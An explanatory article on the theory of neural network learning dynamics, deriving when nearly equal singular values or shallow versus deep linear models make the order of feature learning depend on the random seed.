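# When nearly equal signal strengths or symmetric data make the order of learning depend on the random seed

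## Why do networks usually learn the strongest signal first?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them in small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. Networks usually learn different parts of a task at different speeds. Often the error stays flat for a while, drops, then flattens and drops again, with each drop occurring as the network learns another part of the task. These parts are called features. A feature can be a pattern in the data or a piece of the function that turns inputs into outputs.

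The simplest theory of this behaviour predicts that a network first learns the feature that the data support most strongly, then the next strongest, and so on. Two runs with different random weights should therefore learn the features in the same order, though this consistency becomes fragile when two features have almost the same strength.

### What a seed fixes

A computer produces "random" numbers with a deterministic procedure that starts from a single number, the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. A training run uses this sequence to draw the initial weights and to shuffle the data into batches, the small groups of examples behind each weight update. Some researchers use a separate seed for each. In *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026), a study of networks that learn from a physical model of magnetism, a "model seed" sets the initial weights and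 a "data seed" sets the content and order of the batches. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) varied both across fifty training runs of language models. In other studies, the seed also determines which data are sampled, so changing it slightly changes the strength of the features too.

Both the initial weights and the data order matter in practice. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports how much the image-quality score of an image-generating model varied across seeds. Changing only the initial weights produced 67% of the spread seen when everything varied, and changing only the data order produced 51%. Even two runs with the same seed can drift apart, because processors working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently.

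### Splitting a task into modes

Take a toy dataset with two animals, a canary and a salmon. The network has to give each animal a score for flying and a score for swimming:

| | canary | salmon |
|---|---|---|
| flying | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| swimming | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Each animal has its own input, which is 1 when that animal appears and 0 otherwise. The four numbers in the table are therefore also the input-output correlation matrix, in which each entry is the product of one input and one desired output, summed over all examples.

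The singular value decomposition, or SVD, splits any matrix into a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern pairs one input direction with one output direction, and a number called the singular value gives its weight in the sum. The toy matrix is the sum of two patterns. The first pairs "both animals alike" with "both abilities alike" and has singular value 2. It adds 1 to every score. The second pairs the contrast between canary and salmon with the contrast between flying and swimming, and it has singular value 1. It adds 0.5 to the canary's flying score and the salmon's swimming score, and subtracts 0.5 from the other two scores.

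Each such pair is a mode, and its singular value s is its signal strength. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses a slightly larger example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The mode that separates animals from plants has a larger singular value than the modes that separate bird from fish or flower from tree. Saxe and colleagues were interested in child development, where broad distinctions also tend to come before fine ones.

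### From two layers of weights to an S-shaped curve

A linear network with one hidden layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix, W₁, to get the activity of the hidden neurons, then multiplies that activity by a second matrix, W₂, to get the output W₂W₁x. Because there is no nonlinear step between the two multiplications, a single matrix could compute anything the network can. But the network learns differently from a single matrix because its error depends on a product of weights.

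Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how networks learn the strongest signal first in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the squared error, in steps whose size depends on the learning rate λ. As λ shrinks, the steps approach a smooth path called gradient flow, described by differential equations with a time constant τ = 1/λ. The solution assumes this limit, and also that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, as in the toy dataset.

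Consider one mode of strength s. Let a be the strength of the connection from its input direction into the hidden layer, and b the strength of the connection from there to its output direction. The network currently reproduces the mode with strength u = ab, and the error is proportional to (s − ab)². Gradient flow then gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)  and  τ db/dt = a(s − ab).

By the product rule, τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If a and b are equal, a² and b² are both equal to u, and two equations become one:

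τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

This is the logistic equation, familiar from population growth. The speed of learning is proportional to what the network has already learned, u, and to what is still missing, s − u. Learning is slow at first because u is tiny, then fast, then slow again as u approaches s. With u₀ for the value of u at the start, the solution is the S-shaped curve

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀).

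Setting u to s/2 gives the half-learning time, (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1). For small initial weights this is very nearly

t½ ≈ (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀).

*An Analytic Theory of Generalization Dynamics and Transfer Learning* (Lampinen and Ganguli, 2018) says that the curve rises sharply at this time and describes learning as a wave that sweeps from large singular values to small ones.

A mode's half-learning time depends on its signal strength s, which is a property of the data, and its initial overlap u₀, which measures how far the random initial weights already point towards the mode. With the data held fixed, only u₀ changes with the seed, and its effect is weak because the half-learning time depends on it logarithmically. Doubling s roughly halves the half-learning time, but doubling u₀ from one millionth, with s = 1, shortens it by only 5%. This difference is the main reason why different seeds usually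 give the same order.

Random weights start a and b at different values, but training soon makes them equal. While both are small, their sum grows exponentially and their difference shrinks at the same rate, so the effective overlap is ((a + b)/2)². With many hidden neurons, a and b become lists of weights, one per neuron, and the products become sums over the neurons.

Learning the strongest signal first depends on the hidden layer. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2018 that in a network with a single weight matrix that starts at zero, each mode follows s(1 − e^(−t/τ)). Every mode therefore reaches half its final strength s at the same time, τ ln 2, however strong it is.

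### Why the starting point is a saddle

At the origin, where a = b = 0, both rates of change are zero, so a network with weights of exactly zero would never learn. But the error falls if a and b move away from zero with the same sign and rises if their signs are opposite, so the origin is not a minimum. A point where the gradient is zero but the error can still fall in some directions is called a saddle.

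Small random weights start the network close to this saddle, where the product ab is negligible compared with s and the equations reduce to τ da/dt = sb and τ db/dt = sa. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so both grow exponentially, as e^(st/τ), and their product grows as e^(2st/τ). Each mode grows at its own rate, so even a modest difference in strength becomes a large difference in size if growth continues long enough. According to *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021), the fastest path away from the origin follows the largest singular value.

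*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) quantifies how far the strongest mode gets ahead of the others. Suppose the initial weights are Gaussian with a small standard deviation ε, and the two largest strengths are s₁ and s₂. When the weights along the strongest mode reach ordinary size, the weights along all the others are still only of order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). For strengths 2 and 1, that is the square root of ε, or about 0.03 if ε is 0.001. The network then approaches a second saddle, where it reproduces the first mode and almost nothing else, and the process repeats among the remaining modes. In a linear network, these plateaus always have a way out because every stationary point other than the best solution is a saddle, a result from Baldi and Hornik (1989) that Saxe and colleagues relied on.

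### How well the prediction holds up

The S-shaped curve is exact only if the modes start out decoupled, each with its own direction in the space of hidden neurons. Random weights mix the modes, and extra terms in the equations then make them compete until they separate. Saxe and colleagues simulated a network with 32 hidden neurons that learned to match 32 input patterns to 1,000 output features, with an initial overlap of one millionth. When the weights started small and random, the simulated curves stayed close to the formula, with some delay. A network with a nonlinear function (the hyperbolic tangent) in its hidden layer behaved similarly, though the researchers warned that this probably depends on the problem.

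Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, repeated the linear experiment on tasks with two modes and with five. Rabinowitz counted the training steps each mode took to reach a given fraction of its final strength, and modes with larger singular values took fewer steps. A fraction is a sensible measure because comparing absolute strengths would make a strong mode look ahead merely because its final strength is greater. Below, a mode counts as learned once it reaches half its final strength.

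*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, October 2026) gives a proof for networks that start with output weights of zero and random input weights, whose scale is controlled by a small number ρ. At first, the directions in the network's input-output map turn towards the modes of the data while the error barely changes. The network then learns the modes one after another, reaching a mode of strength σ at time ln(1/ρ)/(2σ), which is the half-learning time in different notation. As ρ goes to zero, strongest-first order holds with probability one. However, two neighbouring modes separate at a rate proportional to the difference between their strengths, so modes of nearly equal strength take a long time to separate.

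In the one case that *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) illustrates, a six-layer linear network learned five modes from strongest to weakest, whether each step used the full dataset or a random batch. Learning was slower with random batches.

The training method or earlier training can keep a network from learning the strongest signal first. Spectral gradient descent, an idealized form of the optimizer Muon, makes all modes grow at the same rate, and a derivation in *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that the smaller ones then finish first. Networks that Rabinowitz had first trained on many regression problems learned nearly all the modes of a new problem together. Both exceptions occur whatever the random seed. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) leaves open whether networks always learn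 modes one at a time when every mode interacts with the others.

### What a different seed can change

Two runs with different seeds never end up with identical weights, but most of the differences don't affect the order of learning. Some only affect which neurons represent each mode. In a linear network, the initial weights determine this, because rotating the hidden layer and undoing the rotation in the next layer doesn't change any output. Saxe and colleagues compared two networks that started from different small random weights. Individual neurons responded to the items quite differently, but the pattern of similarities between items in the hidden layer was almost the same in both networks.

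The seed can also change when a network learns each task without changing the order. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports on language-model-style networks of six sizes, with three seeds per size. The step at which a network mastered a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds, but the networks still learned the easy tasks early and the hard ones late. The fifty language models of van der Wal and colleagues went through the same broad phases at about the same steps, apart from two runs in which the error suddenly spiked.

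An order reversal is a run in which the network learns the weaker of two features first. In the toy dataset, the strengths are 2 and 1. If τ is 1 and both initial overlaps are one millionth, the stronger mode is half-learned at time 3.63 and the weaker at 6.91. For the weaker mode to be half-learned first, its initial overlap would have to be about 700 times larger than the stronger mode's. Each overlap is a sum over all hidden neurons, which reduces the effect of chance in any single neuron. Even with only ten hidden neurons and Gaussian weights, the probability of such a ratio is below one in a billion, so the random seed is very unlikely to reverse the order.

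If the canary instead scores 1.025 for flying and 0.025 for swimming, and the salmon scores the reverse, the two modes keep the same directions but their strengths become 1.05 and 1. With the same overlaps as before, the half-learning times are 6.60 and 6.91. The weaker mode now needs an overlap only 1.84 times as large as the stronger mode's to be learned first, and two random draws from the same distribution easily differ by that much. The stronger mode still has an advantage, but the seed can reverse the order. How often it does so depends on how widely the overlaps vary between seeds. If the strengths were exactly equal, the overlaps alone would determine the order.

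## How close can two singular values be before the order becomes random?

In a linear network with one hidden layer, the random seed starts to affect the order of learning when two singular values differ by only a few percent. If they are equal, each mode comes first in half of all runs. As the gap widens, the share of runs in which the weaker mode comes first falls smoothly towards zero, at a rate that depends mainly on the number of hidden neurons.

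Gradient flow on a fixed dataset is the simplest setting for this question. It has no batch noise, step size or data sampling, so only the initial weights are random. Most published analyses of this setting don't give a number for how close the singular values can be. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* notes that when a network's modes don't interact, they are certain to be learned strongest first only if they all start from the same value. Lampinen and Ganguli analyse a network in which every mode starts from the same small value, so random differences between starting values can't affect the order.

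### The head start that the weaker mode needs

Let the weaker mode have strength s and the stronger mode (1 + δ)s, so that δ is the relative gap. Write u₂ for the weaker mode's initial overlap and u₁ for the stronger mode's. The half-learning times are then

weaker mode: (τ/2s) ln(s/u₂)

stronger mode: (τ/2(1 + δ)s) ln((1 + δ)s/u₁).

An order reversal occurs when the first time is shorter than the second. Multiplying both by 2(1 + δ)s/τ and collecting the terms gives

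ln(u₂/u₁) > δ ln(s/u₂) − ln(1 + δ).

The left side is the weaker mode's log-lead, the logarithm of the ratio between the two overlaps. On the right, ln(1 + δ) is roughly δ, which is small next to δ ln(s/u₂) if the initial weights are small. The logarithm also hardly changes when u₂ varies by a factor of two or so, which means that a typical overlap u₀ can replace it. What remains is a simple rule for small gaps:

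log-lead > δ ln(s/u₀).

The network learns a mode once the mode has grown by a factor of about s/u₀. In the time the weaker mode takes to do this, the stronger mode could grow by that factor raised to the power 1 + δ. The stronger mode therefore gains an extra factor of (s/u₀)^δ, and the weaker mode is learned first only if it starts out larger by at least that extra factor.

Saxe and colleagues used an initial overlap of one millionth in their simulations, so s/u₀ is about a million for a strength near 1. The extra factor the weaker mode requires is then 1.15 for a gap of 1%, 2.0 for 5% and 4.0 for 10%. The rule slightly overestimates this factor because it leaves out ln(1 + δ). In the earlier example with strengths 1.05 and 1, the full formula gave 1.84 rather than 2.0.

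If δ is zero, any lead is enough to determine the order of learning. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) relied on this in a deeper network, adding a little Gaussian noise to the initial weights so that the network would learn equal singular values at slightly different times.

### The head start that chance provides

To estimate how large a log-lead random weights usually produce, we start with the weights for one mode. With h hidden neurons, a and b are lists of h weights each, and the network reproduces the mode with strength a·b, the sum of the h products.

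As with single weights, early training amplifies the average, p = (a + b)/2, and shrinks half the difference, q = (a − b)/2. Since a·b equals |p|² − |q|² and q shrinks toward zero, the effective initial overlap is the initial value of |p|², and the initial a·b is a poor estimate of it. With random weights, the initial a·b is as likely to be negative as positive, but a negative value has no lasting effect.

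Zhang and colleagues use nearly the same quantity in their theorem on Gaussian initial weights. They project each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights onto the growing direction of the strongest mode. When only one mode is strongest, the squared lengths of these projections add up to 2|p|².

Stöger and Soltanolkotabi (2021), in *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning*, compare this early phase to the power method, which finds the dominant direction of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying a random starting point by the matrix. Each multiplication scales the component along each direction by that direction's fixed factor. If two factors are almost equal, the ratio between their components stays close to its random initial value for many steps, so the component that started larger keeps its head start.

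Suppose all weights are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation ε. Each of the h entries of p is then Gaussian with variance ε²/2, and |p|² is ε²/2 times a chi-squared variable with h degrees of freedom, which is the sum of h squared standard Gaussian numbers. The directions of the modes don't matter, because independent Gaussian weights have the same distribution along every direction. Different modes have perpendicular input and output directions, so their overlaps are independent. Starting the output weights at zero, as Martin and colleagues do, changes the variance of p but not the chi-squared shape of |p|².

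A chi-squared variable with h degrees of freedom has mean h and standard deviation √(2h), so it typically varies by a fraction √(2/h) of its mean. When that fraction is small, the logarithm varies by about the same amount. The log-lead is the difference between two such logarithms. Their variances add up to 2/h + 2/h = 4/h, which gives a standard deviation of

2/√h.

For ten hidden neurons this is 0.63 (the exact value is 0.67), so one mode typically starts with nearly twice the overlap of the other. For 100 neurons it is 0.20, and the typical ratio is only about 1.2. The scale of the weights, ε, does not affect the ratio, because doubling every weight multiplies both overlaps by four.

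### The critical gap

The seed and the signal are evenly matched when the log-lead that the weaker mode needs equals one standard deviation of the log-lead that chance provides. Setting δ ln(s/u₀) equal to 2/√h gives a critical relative gap of

δ_c ≈ 2 / (√h ln(s/u₀)).

This formula is calculated directly from the half-learning times and is not a published result. It assumes that each mode grows independently, an assumption examined below.

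For s/u₀ of one million, the critical gap is 4.6% with ten hidden neurons and 1.4% with 100. A log-lead is close to normally distributed, and a normal variable lies more than one standard deviation above its mean about 16% of the time, so two modes at the critical gap should reverse order in about 16% of runs. This falls to about 2% at twice the critical gap and about 0.1% at three times. The critical gap shrinks with the square root of the number of hidden neurons but only with the logarithm of s/u₀, so halving it takes either four times as many neurons or squaring s/u₀.

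The probabilities below come from the full half-learning times and the exact distribution of the overlaps, with s/u₀ again equal to one million on average.

| Relative gap | Reversals with 10 hidden neurons | Reversals with 100 hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 26% |
| 5% | 17% | 0.09% |
| 10% | 3% | about one in a billion |

At a gap of 1%, even the wider network (100 neurons) often reverses the order. With 1,000 neurons, the order reverses in about 2% of runs. At a gap of 5%, the narrow network reverses it in about one run in six and the 100-neuron network in fewer than one in a thousand. The simple rule is accurate enough for common reversals but underestimates rare ones. For a 5% gap and 100 neurons, it gives about 0.03%, a third of the value in the table, because the small term it leaves out matters more in the tail of the distribution.

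The same comparison can be made in training time. In the earlier example with strengths 1.05 and 1, equal overlaps put the stronger mode 0.31 time units ahead. Random overlaps change this lead by about 0.32 units with ten neurons, which is as large as the lead itself, and by about 0.10 units with 100 neurons, which is a third of it.

These percentages depend somewhat on what counts as learned. The time to reach a fraction f of the final strength contains an extra term, ln(f/(1 − f)), which is zero at one half. For a 5% gap and ten neurons, the weaker mode is first to reach 10% of its final strength in about 21% of runs, first to reach half in 17%, and first to reach 90% in 13%. The percentage falls because the stronger mode rises faster and, in some runs, overtakes the weaker one partway up. Anyone counting reversals needs to fix the threshold in advance.

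In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, changing the width of a linear network had little effect on how its error fell over time. This is consistent with the table, because widening a network makes the order more reliable only if the order was in doubt. Their three signal strengths were in the ratio 1 to ½ to ⅓, so the relative gaps were 100% and 50%, far too large for chance to reverse the order at any reasonable width.

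The table also keeps the typical overlap fixed. That overlap is hε²/2, so to reach one millionth, the weights need a standard deviation of about 0.00045 in a network with ten neurons and about 0.00014 in one with 100. If the weights kept the same spread as the network grew, u₀ would rise in proportion to h. This would offset only a small part of the benefit of width, because u₀ enters the formula only through its logarithm.

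### Whether the modes really grow independently

Random weights mix the modes, which then compete through interaction terms in the full equations from Saxe and colleagues. These terms contain products of three weights, while the terms that drive early growth contain only one. The interaction terms are therefore negligible until some mode has become large, so competition does not change the random head starts during the early phase.

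Modes of nearly equal strength become large at nearly the same time, which is when their interaction matters. Saxe and colleagues measured the interaction's effect on timing in 100 runs with different random weights. They compared each mode's half-learning time with the formula for an isolated mode, and attributed the delay they found in linear networks to competition between modes. But a delay shared by two modes needn't change their order.

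An exact solution makes it possible to check. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, study a close relative of the linear network. It has one weight matrix U, used twice, and it learns to reproduce a symmetric target matrix Y as UUᵀ. The product W = UUᵀ follows the equation

dW/dt = WY + YW − 2W²,

a type of equation, known as a matrix Riccati equation, that has a closed-form solution for any starting weights, including starts in which all the modes interact. The two-matrix network turns into this system once the early phase has made a and b equal, with the columns of U playing the role of the hidden neurons.

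For two modes, the closed-form solution depends on one extra number, the cosine c of the angle between their weight lists at the start. In the borderline case where both modes reach half strength at the same moment, their interaction adds ½ ln(1/(1 − c²)) to the logarithm in each half-learning time. For random directions c² averages 1/h, so with ten neurons the extra amount is typically about 0.05, compared with 13.8 for ln(s/u₀). At a gap of 5%, the log-lead needed for a reversal rises by only about 0.003. The interaction delays both modes almost equally and barely affects which comes first, so the independence assumption is a good one for a pair of modes that is stronger than the rest.

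The formula for the critical gap needs a correction for modes learned late in the sequence. Once the network has learned a strong mode, that mode occupies one direction in the space of hidden neurons. In the closed form, the remaining modes can then grow only from the part of their initial weights perpendicular to that direction. After the network has learned k modes, the overlaps of the rest therefore follow chi-squared distributions with h − k degrees of freedom, so h − k should replace h in the formula.

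In a network with 32 hidden neurons that has already learned 20 modes, the next two modes have 12 degrees of freedom instead of 32. If s/u₀ is one million, their critical gap is 4.2%, compared with 2.6% for the first pair. When few neurons are left, the order in which weak modes are learned therefore depends more on chance than would be expected from the total width.

Close strengths also make it harder to tell which mode a partly trained network has learned. Suppose two modes with a 5% gap are both near half strength in a network with ten neurons. The small remaining interaction between them is usually enough to make the network's own singular vectors nearly equal mixtures of the two. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* describes a related effect between layers. In a simulated network with several pairs of almost identical strengths, neighbouring layers moved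 towards alignment as the network learned the first mode of a pair and away from it as the network learned the second. Labelling the largest singular component of the network's current output map "the first mode" could therefore be misleading. It is safer to measure how strongly the network reproduces each mode of the data, which u denotes throughout.

### A published condition for learning modes one at a time

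Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019) proved in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* that networks learn modes in sequence as their initial weights approach zero. This result doesn't establish how small the weights must be in a particular case, but Min and Vidal later gave a condition for weights of finite size.

Their theorem covers a target with distinct strengths σ₁ > σ₂ > … and an initial matrix U(0) equal to √α times a fixed matrix of any shape, provided that U(0)U(0)ᵀ is invertible. That requires at least as many hidden neurons as the target has dimensions. The main condition is that, for every neighbouring pair of strengths,

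ln(c_ε/α) / ln(C_ε/α) > σₖ₊₁/σₖ, with c_ε = ε/(16M²) and C_ε = 16σ₁²M²/ε.

(The theorem also requires α to be no larger than c_ε/M.) If the condition holds, then after the network learns the kth mode, it reproduces the k strongest modes and almost nothing else for a period. This period runs from time ln(C_ε/α)/(2σₖ) to ln(c_ε/α)/(2σₖ₊₁).

α sets the scale of the starting weights and plays the role of the initial overlap. Here ε is the largest error allowed during each period, not the spread of the weights. It can't exceed 1 or the weakest non-zero strength.

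M measures how uneven the start is. Once α is divided out of the starting matrix, M is the larger of the matrix's largest eigenvalue and the reciprocal of its smallest. If α is chosen to make M as small as possible, M² is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. This ratio equals 1 if all modes start with the same overlap and perpendicular weights, and it rises if some modes start with more overlap than others or if their weights point in similar directions.

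The remaining two quantities mark the end of one mode's growth and the beginning of the next. Exponential growth from α to C_ε at the stronger mode's rate takes time ln(C_ε/α)/(2σₖ). C_ε is well above the mode's final strength to allow for the extra time real growth takes as it slows near the end. Growth at the weaker mode's rate reaches the low level c_ε at time ln(c_ε/α)/(2σₖ₊₁), and until then the weaker mode is too small to notice. The condition on the ratio of logarithms ensures that the first time comes before the second.

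Writing σₖ as (1 + δ)σₖ₊₁ turns the condition into

δ ln(c_ε/α) > ln(C_ε/c_ε),

which has the same form as the reversal condition. In both, the relative gap multiplied by a logarithm of the starting scale has to exceed some number. For a fixed order, that number is the weaker mode's log-lead. For Min and Vidal's condition it is much larger, and their simpler theorem for starts with perfectly separated modes shows why. There the right-hand side is

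2 ln(σ₁/ε) + ln(largest initial overlap / smallest initial overlap).

The first term reflects the time a mode needs to climb from ε to within ε of its final strength, and it does not depend on chance. The second term is the greatest log-lead that any mode has over another. Min and Vidal's theorem guarantees stage separation, in which one mode's S-shaped curve nearly finishes before the next visibly begins. A fixed order requires only that the curves' midpoints come in the right sequence, so the curves may overlap almost completely.

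Suppose the strongest mode has strength 1, the tolerance is 0.1, the starting scale α is one millionth, and all modes start with equal overlaps and perpendicular weights. Neither mode has a head start, so the stronger one is learned first however small the gap. For the stages to separate, the simpler theorem requires a gap of at least 40%, while the general theorem requires 116%, meaning one strength is more than twice the other.

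For two modes and ten hidden neurons with Gaussian weights, the median M² is about 2.2, and the required gap rises to roughly 150%. With M equal to 1, the general theorem covers a 5% gap only if α is below about 10⁻⁹⁰.

This strictness comes partly from Min and Vidal's proof, which splits the error into blocks and bounds each by a quarter of ε. These bounds help explain the factors of 16. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so modes that fail it may still separate well. The theorem also covers every starting shape with a given M, including the worst, whereas the critical gap describes typical random weights. For random weights, Min and Vidal note that if M stays below some bound with a given probability, the theorem applies with at least that probability, but they don't work out the bound.

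In the network with 100 hidden neurons and a gap of 5%, the stronger mode is learned first in more than 999 runs out of 1,000. The error still appears to fall in a single drop, because the two modes' midpoints are only 0.31 time units apart and each mode takes about 2.2 units to climb from 10% to 90% of its final strength. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues made all three strengths equal, every plateau after the first disappeared.

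## Does a smaller initialization or a deeper network make the order certain?

Smaller initial weights and extra layers both make the stages of learning more distinct, but neither necessarily determines which feature is learned first. With one hidden layer, the strongest-first order becomes more reliable as the initial weights shrink, but only slowly. With two or more hidden layers, if each feature has its own separate weights, the overall scale of the weights hardly affects the order, and a modest head start for a weaker feature reverses it however small the weights are.

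The 100-neuron network with a 5% gap learned in a nearly fixed order, but without clearly separate stages. Deeper networks can have such stages, but in an order that changes from seed to seed.

### A model with adjustable depth

Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, studied a model in which depth is a single number, N. Each feature has one weight w, and the model reproduces the feature with strength σ = wᴺ. N plays the role of the number of weight matrices, so N = 2 corresponds to one hidden layer. If σ* is the feature's signal strength, gradient flow gives (in suitable time units)

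dσ/dt = σ^(2 − 2/N) (σ* − σ).

For N = 1, every feature approaches its final strength at the same rate. For N = 2, the equation is again the logistic equation. Gissin and colleagues proved that the equation for general N also governs a linear network of N full matrices if each matrix starts as the same small multiple of the identity and the target is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues.

In their analysis, all features start from the same value σ₀, so chance doesn't affect the order and the stronger feature is always learned first. They study when the stages separate. They call two stages distinct if, at some moment, the stronger feature has reached at least a fraction f of its final strength while the weaker is still at or below a fraction s of its own. Below, f is 0.9 and s is 0.1.

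### How small the start must be for separate stages

The time a feature takes to reach a given fraction of σ* is the integral of dσ / [σ^(2 − 2/N)(σ* − σ)] from σ₀ to that level. Stages separate if the stronger feature reaches fraction f of its σ* no later than the weaker feature reaches fraction s of its own. This holds whenever σ₀ is below some threshold. Gissin and colleagues couldn't solve for the threshold exactly, so they bounded it above and below by replacing the factor σ* − σ with its extreme values.

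Let r be the ratio of the stronger signal to the weaker. In their Theorem 2 the upper bound, as a fraction of the weaker strength, is

N = 2: s · (s/(rf))^((1 − s)/(r − 1))

N ≥ 3: s · ((r − 1)/(r − s))^(N/(N − 2)).

The lower bounds have the same form, except that the exponent for N = 2 is 1/((1 − f)(r − 1)) and the fraction in brackets for N ≥ 3 is (1 − f)(r − 1)/(1 + (1 − f)(r − 1)).

For N = 2, the relative gap r − 1 is in the denominator of an exponent, so the threshold shrinks exponentially as the gap closes. For N ≥ 3, the gap is in the base, so the threshold shrinks only as a power of the gap. Halving a 5% gap lowers the upper bound from about 10⁻¹⁹ to about 10⁻³⁶ for N = 2, but only divides it by about seven for N = 3.

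The table gives the values for a strength ratio of 1.05. The last column comes from evaluating the integrals directly.

| N | Stages certain to separate below | Stages cannot separate above | Actual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻¹⁹⁶ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

For N = 2, no practical initialization separates two features this close in strength, because the starting value σ₀ would have to be far below even the upper bound of 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. For N = 3, a σ₀ of about 10⁻⁵ is enough. Since σ₀ is the cube of a weight in this case, that corresponds to a weight of about 0.02.

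With the starting value fixed at one millionth, separate stages require a gap of 41% for N = 2 but only about 2% for N = 3.

Experiments with full matrices give the same result. *Greedy low-rank learning* is an idealized procedure that fits the best matrix of rank one, then rank two, and so on. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) compares it with gradient descent on a 20 × 20 target of rank three. Gradient descent passed much closer to the procedure's intermediate solutions with three or more layers than with two. Two-layer networks needed a far smaller initialization to keep the matrix close to low rank. Adding layers beyond the third brought little improvement. The supporting theory covers only networks that start from multiples of the identity.

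### Letting the features start at different values

Random weights give features different starting values, which Theorem 2 doesn't allow for. The same equation shows what happens to their order.

While σ is far below σ*, the equation is close to dσ/dt = σ* σ^(2 − 2/N). For N ≥ 3 its solution is

σ(t)^(−(1 − 2/N)) = σ₀^(−(1 − 2/N)) − (1 − 2/N) σ* t.

The right side falls steadily and reaches zero at a finite time, when σ shoots upwards. That time is

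t ≈ N / ((N − 2) σ* σ₀^(1 − 2/N)).

The true half-learning time differs from this by an amount that stays bounded as σ₀ shrinks, so for small starts the formula determines the order. The network learns the weaker feature first if its product σ* σ₀^(1 − 2/N) is the larger of the two, which means

(weaker feature's start) / (stronger feature's start) > r^(N/(N − 2)).

This condition was calculated directly from Gissin and colleagues' equation and is not a published result. It depends only on the ratio of the starting values, so dividing both by a million does not affect it.

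For N = 3 and a strength ratio of 1.05, the required ratio is 1.05³, or 1.158, so a head start of about 16% reverses the order at any small initialization scale. For N = 2, the required head start depends on the scale, as the rule from the previous section shows: log-lead > δ ln(s/u₀). The table compares the head starts the weaker feature needs, using the full half-learning times.

| N | Stronger feature starts at 10⁻³ | at 10⁻⁶ | at 10⁻¹² |
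|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 84% | 256% |
| 3 | 14% | 16% | 16% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

For N = 2, each millionfold reduction in the starting value roughly doubles the ratio that the weaker feature needs. This makes reversals rarer, but the effect is small for such a large reduction.

The difference arises because, when N is 2, each feature's percentage growth rate stays at σ* while the feature is small, so being ahead brings no further advantage. When N is 3, the percentage rate is σ* σ^(1/3), which rises as the feature grows, so a head start amplifies itself. The next section covers some nonlinear models that show the same contrast.

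### Separate stages in either order

Combining the two calculations shows the effect of a smaller start in a deeper model. With N = 3, a strength ratio of 1.05 and a stronger feature that starts at one millionth, the model learns the stronger feature first if the weaker feature's head start is below about 9%, and the weaker feature first if it is above about 23%. In both cases, the model learns the two features in separate stages. For head starts between these values, the stages overlap.

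If the stronger feature starts at 10⁻¹² instead, this middle range narrows to a small interval around 15.8%. Almost every run then has separate stages, but the head start still decides which feature comes first. So even when a single training run shows clearly separate stages, another seed could give a different order.

Suppose the strengths are 2 and 1, as in the canary and salmon example, and each feature's single weight starts at the absolute value of a Gaussian number with standard deviation 0.001. The weaker feature comes first in about 0.1% of runs for N = 2, 30% for N = 3, and 39% for N = 4. Reducing the standard deviation to one millionth lowers the figure for N = 2 to about one in a million but doesn't change the other two.

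Depth makes the order less certain here because the weaker feature needs a smaller head start to be learned first. Its initial weight must be r^(1/(N − 2)) times as large as the stronger feature's, where r is the strength ratio. For a ratio of 2, this factor is 2 for N = 3 but only 1.41 for N = 4. These percentages are high partly because each feature has only one weight. Averaging over many neurons would reduce the role of chance, as it does with one hidden layer.

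### Why sharing weights changes the answer

The scale-free condition depends on each feature having its own weights in every layer. A linear network can be set up this way, and *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* proves that gradient flow then keeps the modes separate throughout training. But ordinary random weights mix the modes from the start.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies networks whose neurons output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Near the origin, multiplying all the weights of an L-layer network by α multiplies the main part of the loss that depends on the weights by αᴸ. Gradient flow can then be split into a change in the direction of the vector of all weights and growth in its length. Starting with smaller weights changes how fast the direction moves but not the path it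 takes. It also gives the direction more opportunity to settle before the weights become large.

A smaller initialization therefore brings the weights closer to the direction they were already heading for. Whether this favours the strongest feature depends on how many directions are stable. In the model with separate weights and N ≥ 3, each feature has a stable direction, and the initial ratio selects one of them. For N = 2, only the strongest feature's direction is stable, so a smaller initialization always favours that feature. *Lazy vs hasty* (George, Lajoie and Baratin, 2022) likewise found that, in a two-layer type of model with unequal starting values, the strongest mode converges before any weaker one moves as the common scale goes to zero.

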